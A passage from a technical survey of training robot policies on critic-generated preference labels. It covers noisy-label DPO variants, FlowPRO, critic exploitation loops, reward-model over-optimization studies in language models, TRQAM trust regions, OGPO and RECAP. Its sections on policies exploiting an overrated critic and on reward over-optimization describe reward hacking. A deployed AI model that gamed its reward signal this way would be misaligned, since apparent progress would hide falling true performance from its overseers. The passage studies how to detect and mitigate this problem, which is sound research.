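where d is the number of parameters and n the number of pairs. Matching the accuracy of DPO on correct labels therefore takes about 1/(1 − 2q)² times as many pairs, which is 1.6 times as many at q = 0.1 and 25 times as many at q = 0.4. This form of the guarantee is for log-linear policies, a much simpler class than neural networks, and it requires the starting policy to cover the relevant kinds of actions. For neural networks, the bound includes an error that more data do not remove. The proof also requires flips to be random and the flip rate to be known.

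Their main experiment met the conditions on the labels. They trained a language model to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using 10,000 pairs labeled by a sentiment model, with 40% of the labels flipped at random. The same sentiment model scored the results, with 1 as the best possible score.

| Training method | Average score after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| DPO, correct labels | 0.99 |
| Robust DPO, 40% flipped | 0.99 |
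| DPO, 40% flipped | 0.88 |
| Label smoothing, 40% flipped | 0.83 |
| IPO, 40% flipped | 0.82 |

Label smoothing did worse than plain DPO even though 40% of the labels were wrong. This is some evidence that smoothing helped PAO-DP mainly by restraining the policy. In the review task, the policy had to move far from its starting point, so restraint was a disadvantage. Smoothing did help when Chowdhury and colleagues used it to train a separate reward model, raising the final score from 0.78 to 0.87.

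They also tested robust DPO on human preferences between chatbot answers, where nobody knows the true flip rate. With a small model, robust DPO raised the win rate by 24.3 percentage points over the starting model, compared with 22.2 for DPO. With a larger model, the gain was 51.2 points, compared with 45.8 for DPO.

### When the errors are not random

A critic's errors only partly meet these conditions. If a dataset contains many slightly different versions of A and B, and the critic's errors on them are independent, some labels will favor A and others B, so robust DPO can make the errors cancel out. But a single value of q cannot fit every pair. By the earlier formula, critic errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 flip 24% of the labels for A and B but 2% of those for A and C.

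Grasp D is a harder case for robust DPO. In the earlier PAO-DP example, D won about 10% of the pairs, and all those labels were wrong. Setting q to 0.1 would give robust DPO the correct average flip rate, but every comparison with D has the same wrong winner, so no correct labels offset the errors. At the start of training, robust DPO would push the policy towards D 25% harder than plain DPO would. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that their method pushes harder in the wrong direction on flipped pairs, but when flips are random, the correct labels outweigh the flipped ones.

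Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, give each pair its own flip probability, q_x. With p = σ(βg) as the implied probability that the labeled winner wins, their loss is

loss = −log[(1 − q_x) × p + q_x × (1 − p)]

At q_x = 0.5, the pair has no effect on the policy. Above 0.5, training pushes the policy towards the labeled loser. If the label for D over A had a q_x of 0.9, it would initially push the policy towards A with 80% of the force of an ordinary DPO label.

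q_x is hard to estimate. For language models, Xu and colleagues predict it from the length of the two answers, how improbable the model finds them and the difference in their implicit rewards. With critic-made labels, one could add the disagreement within an ensemble. But they learn the predictor from the same labels, and they rely on the model learning general patterns before it memorizes errors. If D wins every comparison, "D is better" is a general pattern too, so the model could learn it early even if it is false. Their guarantee that the policy learns as if from correct labels also requires accurate flip probabilities. For D, estimating these accurately would probably require information from outside the labels, such as a robot trial.

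### Dropping close calls

Margin filtering removes pairs whose scores are nearly equal. According to Xu and colleagues, people often use reward margins to select preference data. Before randomly flipping labels, Chowdhury and colleagues kept only pairs whose true scores differed by more than 0.1. Agent Q applies a similar threshold to estimated Q-values.

With random errors, the filter works well. For A and B, with critic errors of standard deviation 0.1, it has these effects:

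| Minimum difference in scores | Share of pairs kept | Wrong labels among those kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 24% |
| 0.1 | 58% | 14% |
| 0.2 | 26% | 7% |

It also suits hard labels, because near-certainty is most justified for the pairs that remain. But the policy then learns less about choosing between similar good actions.

The filter does not remove large errors on unseen actions. As in the Agent Q example, a threshold of 0.1 drops the correct label for A over B and keeps the wrong label for D over A. When B is the recorded grasp in the PAO-DP example, most pairs compare A with B, and about 10% compare D with B. The threshold removes every A-B pair, so all the remaining labels are wrong. If the recordings are split equally between A, B and C, filtering raises the share of wrong labels from about 10% to about 24%.

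Raising the threshold further doesn't solve the problem. D scores 0.50 higher than C, the largest difference of any pair, so a threshold of 0.4 would keep only that pair, whose label is wrong. A large difference in scores is good evidence only if the critic has a basis for both scores, so CARE-VI also accounts for uncertainty.

### When the policy moves away from both actions

Label smoothing and IPO can limit the gap between two actions' probabilities, but they do not control either probability individually. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO keeps the ratio of the two probabilities close to the reference policy's ratio, yet each probability can move far from its starting value.

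Suppose A and B each start with probability 0.33 and the label marks A as better. One new policy gives A 0.60 and B 0.10, and another gives A 0.10 and B 0.01. With β = 1, the implied probability that A wins is 86% for the first policy and 91% for the second, so the second has the lower DPO loss. But the second policy also raises the total probability of all other grasps from 34% to 89%. *C2-DPO* (2025) describes this effect in language models, where the probabilities of both answers can fall, even to zero.

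With continuous robot actions, the probability can go to any of infinitely many other movements, including ones that no recording contains. Flow policies make this easier because their preference losses usually replace log-probabilities with prediction errors. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlowPRO*, define an action's implicit reward as

r = (β/2) × (reference policy's error − current policy's error)

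The current policy's error cannot fall below zero, so r has an upper limit. But the error can grow indefinitely, so r has no lower limit. Training can therefore keep widening the gap by making the policy worse at producing the rejected action. If the preferred action is similar, the policy may get worse at producing it too.

FlowPRO adds a proximal term to the DPO loss for each of the two actions:

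proximal term = −½ × [log σ(r) + log σ(−r)]

The proximal term is smallest at r = 0 and grows as r moves away in either direction. If the implicit rewards have fallen to −5 for the preferred action and −10 for the rejected one, the DPO loss is only 0.007, but the two proximal terms add 7.5. The combined loss for a single pair is smallest when the rewards are about +0.76 and −0.76. Label smoothing at q = 0.18 gives the same gap between the rewards, but the proximal term also keeps the probabilities of both actions near their values under the reference policy.

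The full FlowPRO loss includes an imitation term that trains the policy to reproduce the preferred action. Wu and colleagues tested each part of the loss on a two-armed robot that packs cosmetics, after one round of preference training. The preference pairs came from people who corrected the robot's mistakes, not from a critic. The table gives success rates for objects placed in familiar areas and in areas the original demonstrations never covered.

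| Training loss | Familiar areas | New areas |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, proximal term and imitation (FlowPRO) | 94% | 91% |
| Imitation alone | 90% | 75% |
| DPO and proximal term | 88% | 81% |
| DPO and imitation | 87% | 70% |
| DPO alone | 13% | 5% |

With DPO alone, the implicit reward of the preferred actions fell to around −100 but stayed above that of the rejected ones. Adding imitation prevented the collapse, but the policy still did slightly worse than with imitation alone. The rejected actions helped only when the loss included the proximal term, and the benefit was largest in new areas.

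After three rounds of training on four tasks, FlowPRO succeeded in 92 to 99% of attempts, depending on the task and the starting model. It beat the advantage-based method from π*0.6 by 2 to 7 percentage points on the same preference data. Each success rate averages three training runs with 100 attempts each, so the larger differences are fairly convincing. The individual loss terms were tested on only one task, but the collapse of plain DPO is too large to be due to chance.

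That collapse happened with human corrections, so better labels alone would not prevent it. Critic-made labels should carry the same risk, and it may be worse if the policy drifts towards actions the critic then has to score. PAO-DP's imitation loss and label smoothing do not directly limit how far the rejected action's probability can fall. A proximal term would limit the damage from a wrong label but not correct it. With β = 1, the label for D over A would still make D about twice as likely and A about half as likely.

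## How the policy exploits errors in the critic

A wrong label does limited harm if training uses it only once, but it does more when the policy's new actions become the next candidates for labelling. The critic then scores more of the actions it overrates, which produces more labels in their favor and moves the policy further towards them. The critic's estimate of the policy's performance keeps rising, while true performance stalls or falls.

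### The exploitation loop

Suppose the robot trains in rounds. Each round applies the closed-form solution behind DPO to the current policy, with β = 0.1 and the critic's scores for the four grasps. The resulting policy becomes the reference policy for the next round and generates its candidates. The critic never changes, because there are no new trials.

| Round | Share of grasp D | Chance that ten candidates include D | Critic's estimate | True success rate | KL divergence from the start |
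|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0 |
| 1 | 9% | 59% | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 37% | 99% | 0.84 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 78% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.25 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 95% | 100% | 0.94 | 0.13 | 4.2 |

The first round helps because it mainly moves probability from C to A and B. After that, the critic's estimate keeps rising, mostly because D becomes more common. By round 4 the critic predicts a success rate of 94%, but the robot lifts the mug only 13% of the time.

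The strength of the loop depends on where the candidates come from. PAO-DP draws them from a model that keeps imitating the recorded data, so D stays at about 1% of the samples no matter how the policy changes. Behavior Preference Regression draws them from the current policy, which is closer to the case in the table.

Bootstrapping can create a second loop inside the critic. If the critic's targets use the policy's own actions, then as the policy chooses D more often, D's false score enters those targets more often and raises the values of the states leading up to D. Implicit Q-learning avoids this loop because its targets use only recorded actions.

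Fresh trials can break both loops. The robot tries D about once in 100 attempts under the starting policy, but about once in 12 after one round. Because the policy exploits the critic's error, the robot tests the overrated grasp sooner, and each dropped mug lowers the critic's score for D. This works only if the critic can distinguish D from good grasps and learns faster than the policy finds other overrated actions.

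### Over-optimization curves

The rise and fall in the table is called over-optimization, and researchers first measured it carefully in language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by marking whichever answer the large model scored higher as preferred, and trained smaller reward models on these hard labels. They then optimized answers against a smaller model's score and treated the large model's score as the truth.

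They optimized in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. In both cases the true score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two simple formulas fit the curves:

best-of-n: true score = d × (m − k × d)

reinforcement learning: true score = d × (m − k × log d)

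The constants m and k depend on the method and the reward model. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = m/(2k). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it with n up to 60,000.

Ordinary random noise would not produce the fall. If errors are independent and normal, the share of a winner's lead that is real is q²/(q² + s²), as given earlier. This share can be small but never negative, so choosing higher scores should always help a little on average. Gao and colleagues derive the same formula and conclude that the errors in their experiments must be of another kind. Grasp D has such an error, because its score is far too high and the action is so rare that the error matters only after the policy has moved.

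More training data and larger reward models both reduced over-optimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. A KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not improve the true score at a given distance from the initial policy. Gao and colleagues caution that this result for the KL penalty may depend on their settings.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model. They used DPO, IPO and a third preference loss, at seven values of β, to train language models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4 judged the summaries. For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference.

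When β was low enough to let the policy move far, performance peaked about a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. IPO was less prone to the problem, as expected from its fixed target gap, and the largest model trained with IPO showed little or none of it. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these curves well. Neither the training loss nor the accuracy on preference pairs predicted the win rate well, so neither would have shown when to stop training.

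Two later papers study how to move the peak. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) uses a reward model to label pairs of summaries. With β at 0.01, nearly all the earlier methods it compares still over-optimized. Its own version of DPO uses importance sampling, which reweights the fixed data to resemble samples from the current policy. This version stayed closer to the reference policy and avoided the decline.

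Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a policy can safely move for a given number of labels. In their theoretical model, the rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the gain in true reward is at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm comes from the limited number of answers the labels cover. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of many normal draws lies only slightly further above the average when the number of draws increases.

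Aouad and colleagues tested this with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a large reward model. The best true score grew roughly with the square root of log M, and the formula explained 95 to 99% of the variation across the settings they tested. The formula still held, with a slightly worse fit, when random noise flipped a third of the labels. They selected or reweighted sampled answers but did not train a policy.

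The result suggests that the safe KL divergence from the reference policy grows only with the logarithm of the number of labels, so ten times as many labels would increase it by about 2.3. With critic-made labels the gain may be even smaller, because extra labels from an unchanged critic add no new information.

All these experiments treat the task as a single step. In a critic for multi-step tasks, bootstrapping can add errors that a reward model doesn't have, so the peak might come earlier.

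### How far a critic error can move the policy

Dong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching*, give a mathematical limit on the damage. They consider a policy that multiplies each action's starting probability by exp(b × Q) and rescales the results to sum to one. This is the closed form behind DPO with b = 1/β, so β = 0.1 means b = 10. If the critic's error is at most e for every action, the policy built from the critic and the one built from the true values satisfy

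KL divergence ≤ 2be

total variation ≤ (exp(2be) − 1) / 2

Total variation is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one policy into the other. Both limits hold because no action's probability can change by more than a factor of exp(2be). An error of e changes the factor exp(bQ) by at most a factor of exp(be), and rescaling can add another factor of exp(be).

Dong and colleagues call this the exponential amplification of critic errors. But total variation can never exceed 1, and the formula passes 1 when be is only 0.55. A case with two equally likely actions shows how loose it is. Suppose A is truly better than B by e, but the critic underrates A by e and overrates B by e, so B appears better by e. A's probability falls from σ(be) to σ(−be), a shift of

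tanh(be/2)

This is the largest possible shift, whatever the number of actions or their starting probabilities.

| be | Limit from the lemma | Largest possible shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 26.8 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 11,013 | 0.99 |

Weighting the critic more heavily increases the possible damage, but the damage levels off. The odds between two actions can still change by a factor of up to exp(2be), which grows exponentially with the critic's weight. This matters for rare actions, because their probability grows almost as fast as their odds until they become common.

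The more serious problem is the assumption that e has a limit. For grasps A, B and C the largest error is 0.05, so with b = 10 at most 24% of the probability can shift. D's error of 0.85 raises that maximum to almost 100%. The actual shift is 21%, because D starts with a probability of only 1%, but it rises to 47% if b doubles. Since D is unseen, a small error measured on recorded grasps is weak evidence that e is small.

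The lemma applies to preference training if the labels are soft and follow the Bradley-Terry formula, since the policy then has the same closed form. It gives no useful limit for hard labels, which treat even a small lead as certain.

### A collapse in offline training

Dong and colleagues demonstrate the danger with an existing method, Q-learning with Adjoint Matching (QAM). QAM starts with a flow policy that imitates recorded data and adjusts it to raise the critic's score. To avoid differentiating through the new policy, QAM carries the critic's gradient back through the original policy's denoising steps. The value of b stays fixed throughout training.

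On Robomimic, a set of simulated manipulation tasks with human demonstrations, QAM's success rate at moving a can fell from over 80% to near zero during offline training. The training loss grew beyond 10²⁰, even though QAM clips large gradients. Most of the settings tested failed in the same way on this task and on a simpler lifting task, so a poor choice of b does not explain the result.

The lemma does not explain a loss of that size either, because it describes a fixed critic, while QAM's critic keeps training on targets that use actions from the changing policy. The second loop described above is therefore a plausible cause, although the experiment does not isolate it.

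Dong and colleagues' own method, TRQAM, keeps the policy within a KL budget. Training aims for a change in the flow policy that is proportional to the critic's gradient divided by a number λ. After each step, TRQAM measures the KL divergence and updates λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (measured KL − budget))

λ rises when the policy has moved farther than the budget allows, which weakens the critic's influence, and falls when the policy has moved less. The divergence is measured over the whole denoising process and is at least as large as the divergence between the final actions, so keeping it within the budget also limits how far the final actions can diverge.

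Adding an ordinary KL penalty to the loss worked less well, because a strong signal from the critic could outweigh it. With this penalty, the divergence drifted well above the budget on the two simpler Robomimic tasks, and success declined. TRQAM stayed close to the budget and remained stable.

In the grasp example, a budget of 0.5 would stop the policy soon after the first round, with a true success rate of about 0.68. A budget of 4 would let the policy shift almost entirely to D. Choosing b directly makes it harder to predict how far the policy will move, because the distance also depends on how widely the critic's scores vary. In one test on three artificial datasets, QAM with b = 1 produced divergences ranging from 0.20 to 0.59.

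The main comparison used 50 navigation and manipulation tasks from the OGBench benchmark. The table gives average success rates after a million steps of offline training, over eight random seeds.

| Method | How it uses the critic | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| TRQAM | Follows its gradient within a KL budget | 68% |
| DSRL | Chooses the starting noise for an unchanged policy | 46% |
| QAM-E | Follows its gradient, then makes a small learned correction | 45% |
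| QAM | Follows its gradient with a fixed b | 35% |
| IFQL | Picks the highest-scoring action from an imitation policy | 35% |

The comparison with QAM best isolates the effect of the adaptive budget, because that is all TRQAM adds to QAM. IFQL's way of choosing candidates is the closest to PAO-DP's. IFQL trains its critic only on recorded actions and draws its candidates from an imitation policy, so neither loop can start. It scored 93% on the medium humanoid maze, better than TRQAM's 84%, but did much worse on most other tasks. Avoiding exploitation is evidently not enough if the imitation policy rarely produces good actions.

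TRQAM's budgets came from a search that included trials in the simulator, which purely offline work would not allow. This tuning explains only a small part of the gain. With one budget of 0.5 for every task, TRQAM still averaged 63%, and nearly all of the drop came from one puzzle domain, where success fell from 99% to 62%. The smaller budget was too restrictive there, so staying close to the original policy can also lower success.

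TRQAM was also less sensitive than QAM to the quality of the critic. On one task from each of the ten domains, reducing the ensemble from ten critics to two lowered TRQAM's score from 73% to 69% and QAM's from 37% to 30%.

### Exploitation despite fresh trials

The appropriate budget, which limits how far the policy can move, changes once the robot can act again. On a giant maze, Dong and colleagues raised the budget from 0.5 to 3 when new trials began, and the policy improved much faster than it did at 0.5. A budget of 4 made the results more variable.

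Patil, Nakamoto and colleagues (2026) found in *OGPO* that a policy can exploit its critic even while the robot is collecting new attempts. Their method starts with a diffusion or flow policy that succeeds at most half the time. The robot collects new attempts, and a critic trains on all of them. For each stored state, the policy samples 32 actions, and the critic scores them. Each action's advantage is its score minus the group average. OGPO makes actions with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, and it limits the size of each update.

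OGPO uses only score differences between actions sampled in the same state, not the critic's gradient, so its results should carry over to preference labels better than those of QAM or TRQAM.

In the basic version, the robot learned to rush. The reward was −1 for every step until the task was complete, so finishing sooner earned a better return. On several Robomimic tasks, successful attempts quickly became shorter, but the success rate fluctuated on a task that required hanging a tool precisely and stopped improving on a long two-arm task.

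Patil and colleagues describe this as over-exploitation of the critic, but the reward may also be responsible. In an invented example, a careful policy succeeds 95% of the time in 100 steps, a hasty one succeeds 85% of the time in 60 steps, and every failure lasts 400 steps. Without discounting, the careful policy's average return is −115 and the hasty one's is −111. Even a perfect critic would rate the hasty policy higher, so more accurate labels would not help, but a larger penalty for failure might.

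Another experiment points more clearly to the critic. Patil and colleagues trained OGPO on an insertion task, varying whether the policy and the critic each received the exact state of the simulation or camera images processed by a pretrained vision-language model.

| Policy's input | Critic's input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact state | Exact state | Trained well |
| Images | Exact state | Trained well |
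| Images | Images | Failed |
| Exact state | Images | Failed |

The policy could learn from images, but the critic could not score actions well enough from them. Patil and colleagues suggest that the richer input makes the critic less accurate and easier to exploit. Averaging the critic's targets over several sampled actions helped only a little. The critic's trouble with images fits *Digi-Q*'s earlier finding that some image-based critics barely distinguish between actions.

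### Repairing the updates

Patil and colleagues' first fix, OGPO+, stores the robot's successful attempts and adds a loss that trains the policy to imitate the actions in them. This loss raises the probability of actions that led to success but doesn't directly penalize other actions. On the tool-hanging task, OGPO+ learned faster and reached a higher success rate. Sampling several actions at test time and picking the one the critic scored highest added little.

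Imitating successes helps because the outcome of an attempt doesn't depend on the critic. If the robot drops the mug whenever it uses D, no attempt with D enters the store, whatever score the critic gives D. Imitation is a less precise fix for long tasks, where a successful attempt can include poor actions that the robot later corrected.

The second repair, OGPO+CA, changes the advantages. Each critic in an ensemble calculates an action's advantage relative to that critic's average for the group. If all the critics agree on the sign, OGPO+CA uses the advantage closest to zero. If they disagree, the action has no effect on the policy.

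The table applies the rule to the five critics from the earlier ensemble example, assuming each critic's group average is 0.66. Grasp E is the good grasp missing from the data.

| Grasp | True success rate | Advantages from the five critics | Advantage used |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | All about +0.12 | About +0.1 |
| C | 0.50 | All about −0.21 | About −0.2 |
| D | 0.10 | +0.29, −0.56, −0.06, −0.36, +0.19 | 0 |
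| E | 0.90 | +0.34, −0.06, +0.29, +0.09, +0.24 | 0 |

The policy learns nothing from either unseen grasp. For E, this is better than the lower confidence bound, which ranked E below A and B and so produced labels against it. But neither the rule nor the bound protects against error if all the critics overrate D.

On Robomimic, OGPO+CA reduced the drop in performance that often occurs when a policy trained offline starts to learn from new trials. Its critics' estimates also stayed closer to the observed returns. With camera images, imitating successes was not enough to make training stable, and the change to the advantages was needed.

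Patil and colleagues conclude that general pessimism, or a penalty for moving away from the original policy, is not the best remedy for exploitation. OGPO and TRQAM address different situations, which may explain why TRQAM's results seem to contradict this conclusion. OGPO starts with a policy that fails at least half the time, and it can test its changes. TRQAM's 68% comes from offline training, where nothing corrects the critic when it overrates an action, so a tight budget is easier to justify. The two papers do not compare their methods directly, so it is unclear how much a budget would help OGPO.

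OGPO also did better when it used the critic aggressively. Weighted regression on the flow policy's training loss, which uses the critic much less aggressively, failed on all the Robomimic tasks tested. Ignoring negative advantages made little difference on the two insertion tasks but lowered success on the long two-armed task. Knowing which actions to avoid helped on that task, which is an argument for keeping the rejected action in a preference pair.

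### What carries over to preference labels

Hard labels offer some protection against extreme errors. According to the analysis in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), the variance of the policy updates in weighted regression grows exponentially with the error in the advantage. It grows only linearly with the variance of the critic's errors when the policy follows the critic's gradient instead. Practical versions of weighted regression therefore cap the weights to limit the variance, but this introduces a bias because all actions at the cap count equally even if their advantages differ.

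A hard label acts like a very strict cap on the critic's score. At the start of training, DPO pushes the policy towards D with the same strength whether the critic scores it at 0.95 or 95. With exponential weights, a score of 95 would outweigh everything else in the batch, provided D was in the data.

The cap limits the push from each label separately and does not change its direction. If candidates come from the current policy, D appears in more of the sets each round and wins every time, so many small pushes in the same direction can move the policy as far as one large push.

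Drawing candidates from a fixed imitation model keeps D at about 10% of the winners, as in the PAO-DP example. Gao and colleagues give the KL divergence for best-of-n sampling as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for ten samples. These figures apply only to the chosen candidates. A policy trained for a long time on hard labels can move further from the reference, so it makes sense to measure that distance during training and stop once it reaches a set limit.

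OGPO+CA's rule can also be adapted to labels by keeping a pair only if every critic prefers the same action. Suppose each of five critics has a 24% chance of ranking A and B wrongly, as in the earlier calculation with s = 0.1. If their errors are independent, all five agree on about 25% of such pairs, and only 0.3% of the agreed labels are wrong. If they all make the same errors, the rule keeps every pair and 24% of the labels remain wrong. Critics trained on the same data probably fall between these two cases. Patil and colleagues did not test the rule on preference pairs.

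Imitating successful attempts is the easiest of these repairs to combine with critic-made labels. PAO-DP already has an imitation loss, but it covers all recorded actions, including those from failed attempts. Restricting the loss to successful attempts requires only one outcome label per attempt.

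## Value functions that mark robot experience as good or bad

RECAP, which Physical Intelligence used to train π*0.6 and published in November 2025, also uses one human-supplied outcome label per attempt, but it keeps the failed attempts. It trains a value function on the outcomes and uses it to mark each recorded action as better or worse than usual. In a technique called advantage conditioning, the policy then learns to imitate every action, good or bad, with the mark as an extra input. When the robot is at work, that input is always set to "better".

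### How RECAP marks an action

Amin and colleagues chose a reward that suits almost any task. Each step gives a reward of −1, and a failed attempt ends with a large extra penalty. The value of a state is therefore the negative of the number of steps left until success, or a very low number if failure is likely. Tasks differ in length, so the researchers rescale the values to lie between −1 and 0.

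The value function receives camera images and the instruction, but not the action. It spreads probability over 201 bins that cover the range of values, and training raises the probability of the bin containing the return that actually followed. The estimate V is the average over the bins. No later estimate enters the target, so there is no bootstrapping. The advantage of a recorded action is then

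advantage = rewards over the next 50 steps + V(state 50 steps later) − V(current state)

Suppose that, before rescaling, the value function predicts 600 more steps until success. After 50 more steps, which take one second at the robot's 50 actions per second, it predicts 520. The advantage is −50 − 520 + 600 = +30, because the robot got 30 steps further than predicted. If the robot had fumbled and the later prediction had been 640, the advantage would have been −90.

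An action gets a positive mark if its advantage exceeds a threshold for the task. Amin and colleagues set the threshold so that about 30% of the demonstration data was positive in pretraining, and about 40% of the robot's own attempts in later rounds. For folding T-shirts and shorts, which the robot already did reliably but slowly, they raised the threshold so that only 10% was positive, which set a higher standard for the actions requested from the robot.

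When a person takes over because the robot is going wrong, RECAP labels all of that person's actions as positive, regardless of the value function. It still uses the value function to label the robot's own actions in that attempt. Labeling every correction as positive assumes that experts always correct well, though Amin and colleagues admit that the quality of interventions varies.

The policy receives the mark as text, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", just before it produces the actions. Training omits the text 30% of the time, so the same network also learns what people and earlier policies did on average. After each round of trials, the policy and the value function train on all the data collected for the task. Each time, they start from their pretrained versions, which helps prevent drift over several rounds.

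### What asking for "better" does

The improved policy has a closed form, much like the one behind DPO:

π_new(a|s) ∝ π_ref(a|s) × [π_ref(a|s, positive) / π_ref(a|s)]^β

Here π_ref is the mixture of people and earlier policies that produced the data. By Bayes' rule, the ratio in brackets is the chance that action a gets a positive mark, divided by the average chance in that state. With β = 1, the right-hand side is π_ref(a|s, positive), which the policy has already learned. A higher β strengthens the effect of the marks, whereas in DPO it weakens the effect of the labels. Amin and colleagues found that high values of β could make the robot's movements too aggressive, so they relied mainly on the threshold.

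An earlier theoretical result guarantees that the new policy is at least as good as the old mixture if an action's chance of a positive mark rises with its true advantage. The table shows the results of applying the formula to recordings in which grasps A, B and C are equally common.

| Which grasps get a positive mark | A | B | C | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
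| True advantage above 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.75 |
| True advantage above 0.1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Any grasp that happened to lift the mug, β = 1 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Any grasp that happened to lift the mug, β = 2 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

In the last two rows, grasp C gets a positive mark half the time because half its attempts succeed. This randomness removes most of the improvement but doesn't reverse it, because the better grasps still get positive marks more often.

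Grasp D, whose score was falsely high in the earlier examples, is not in the table. RECAP marks only recorded actions, so it never needs a score for D.

### Marks compared with preference pairs

A good-or-bad mark and a hard preference label each carry one bit and discard the size of the difference in value. Training with either starts from a reference policy and shifts probability towards the actions that the labels favor. But a preference label compares two actions in the same state, while a mark compares one action with what usually happens from that state. Marks therefore suit robot recordings, which rarely contain two actions from one state, and the critic does not have to score a sampled alternative.

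The drawback is that an error in V(s), which cancels out when two grasps are compared, can change the marks. With a threshold of zero, underrating the starting state by 0.2 makes all three grasps positive, and the policy learns nothing about which is best. Overrating the state by 0.2 makes all three negative, and the policy has no example of "better" in that state. In practice, some of the error should cancel because the value function probably makes a similar mistake one second later.

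DPO lowers the probability of the rejected action, without limit if the label is always the same. RECAP instead trains the policy to imitate the bad action under the negative mark, so it should avoid the collapse that plain DPO suffered in the FlowPRO experiments. RECAP also limits how much the policy can change. If 40% of the actions recorded in a state are positive and β = 1, no action can become more than 2.5 times as likely as before. If only 10% are positive, the limit is ten times.

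FlowPRO outperformed RECAP on the same human corrections, which suggests that training on pairs may still make better use of good labels. But that comparison doesn't show which method is less affected by a critic's mistakes.

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *ALIGN* that filtering the data can keep the same positive actions as advantage conditioning, but it discards the negative ones. To benefit from the negative ones, the policy has to respond to the mark, and a few words of text may barely affect its actions. Wang and colleagues instead fed the mark into every layer of the network that generates actions, and they also trained a new model to produce the marks. Compared with the best earlier method of this kind, success rose from 57% to 90% at stacking bowls and from 33% to 57% at hanging a key, with 30 attempts for each figure. This comparison changes both parts at once, but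 their way of feeding in the marks still worked best when they kept the marks fixed.

### RECAP's results

Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on two-armed robots. The table compares the final policies with those that were trained on demonstrations of the task and then used to collect the first new attempts. Throughput is the number of successful completions per hour.

| Task | Time limit | New data | Change |
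|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 200 s | Two rounds of 300 attempts, no human corrections | Throughput up 50% |
| Folding 11 kinds of laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 500 s | 450 attempts alone, 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Making a double espresso | 200 s | 414 attempts alone, 429 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
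| Assembling cardboard boxes | 600 s | Two rounds of 600 attempts alone and 360 with corrections | Throughput doubled after an initial drop |

Success rates reached about 90% or more on every task except the varied laundry. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours.

These are large gains on difficult tasks, but they don't all come from the marks, because the final policies were also trained on new data, including many human corrections. The T-shirt result is the clearest evidence for the value function because it involved no corrections. Even on that task, Amin and colleagues did not test plain imitation of the successful attempts.

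Amin and colleagues compared RECAP with two other ways of using the value function, on the T-shirt task and with the same data. Weighted regression produced policies that succeeded reasonably often but were much slower. Amin and colleagues object that this method gives little or no weight to much of the data. PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, was stable only when each update was very small, and it performed poorly.

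In another test, they tried to remove a single bad habit, folding a shirt with the collar facing down. The shirt was laid on the table in a position that often led to this mistake. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the robot folded it correctly 97% of the time. The main text attributes this to reinforcement learning without human corrections, but the appendix lists 658 episodes with corrections for the same experiment, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the value function.

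Amin and colleagues name three limitations. People still have to judge outcomes, step in and reset the scene. The robot discovers new behavior only through randomness in its policy or human intervention. Training happens in batches, so the policy and value function don't improve while the robot is working.

*ExToken* (Kong, Qing and colleagues, 2026) addresses the limited exploration by sorting demonstrations into six styles of movement and having the robot try different styles as it collects data. Adding this to a similar method called Evo-RL raised success at folding clothes from 90% to 95%, and from 70% to 90% with unfamiliar items. Each figure is based on only 20 attempts, so the evidence is weak.

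Several groups have adapted RECAP. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026) trains the value function on successes and failures but the policy only on successes, so the policy learns less from bad actions. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a project with 96 robots, uses a single round of RECAP as a baseline and marks the top 30% of moments as positive. *SOP* (2026) keeps the value function fixed while the policy learns from new trials. This is riskier because the policy may reach states that the value function overrates, and new outcomes can't correct those estimates.

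### Learning from observed returns

RECAP avoids several of the critic errors described earlier. It trains its value function on real outcomes, so an overestimate can't spread from one state to another through bootstrapping. It also never picks the highest of several estimates. Its value function doesn't take an action as input, so it can't give a false score to an untried action.

The value function can also overfit. If it memorized the outcome of every recorded attempt, its prediction would fall by exactly one with each step of a successful attempt. Every advantage would then be zero, so the marks would carry no information. Amin and colleagues reduce this overfitting by also training the value function on images and text from the web.

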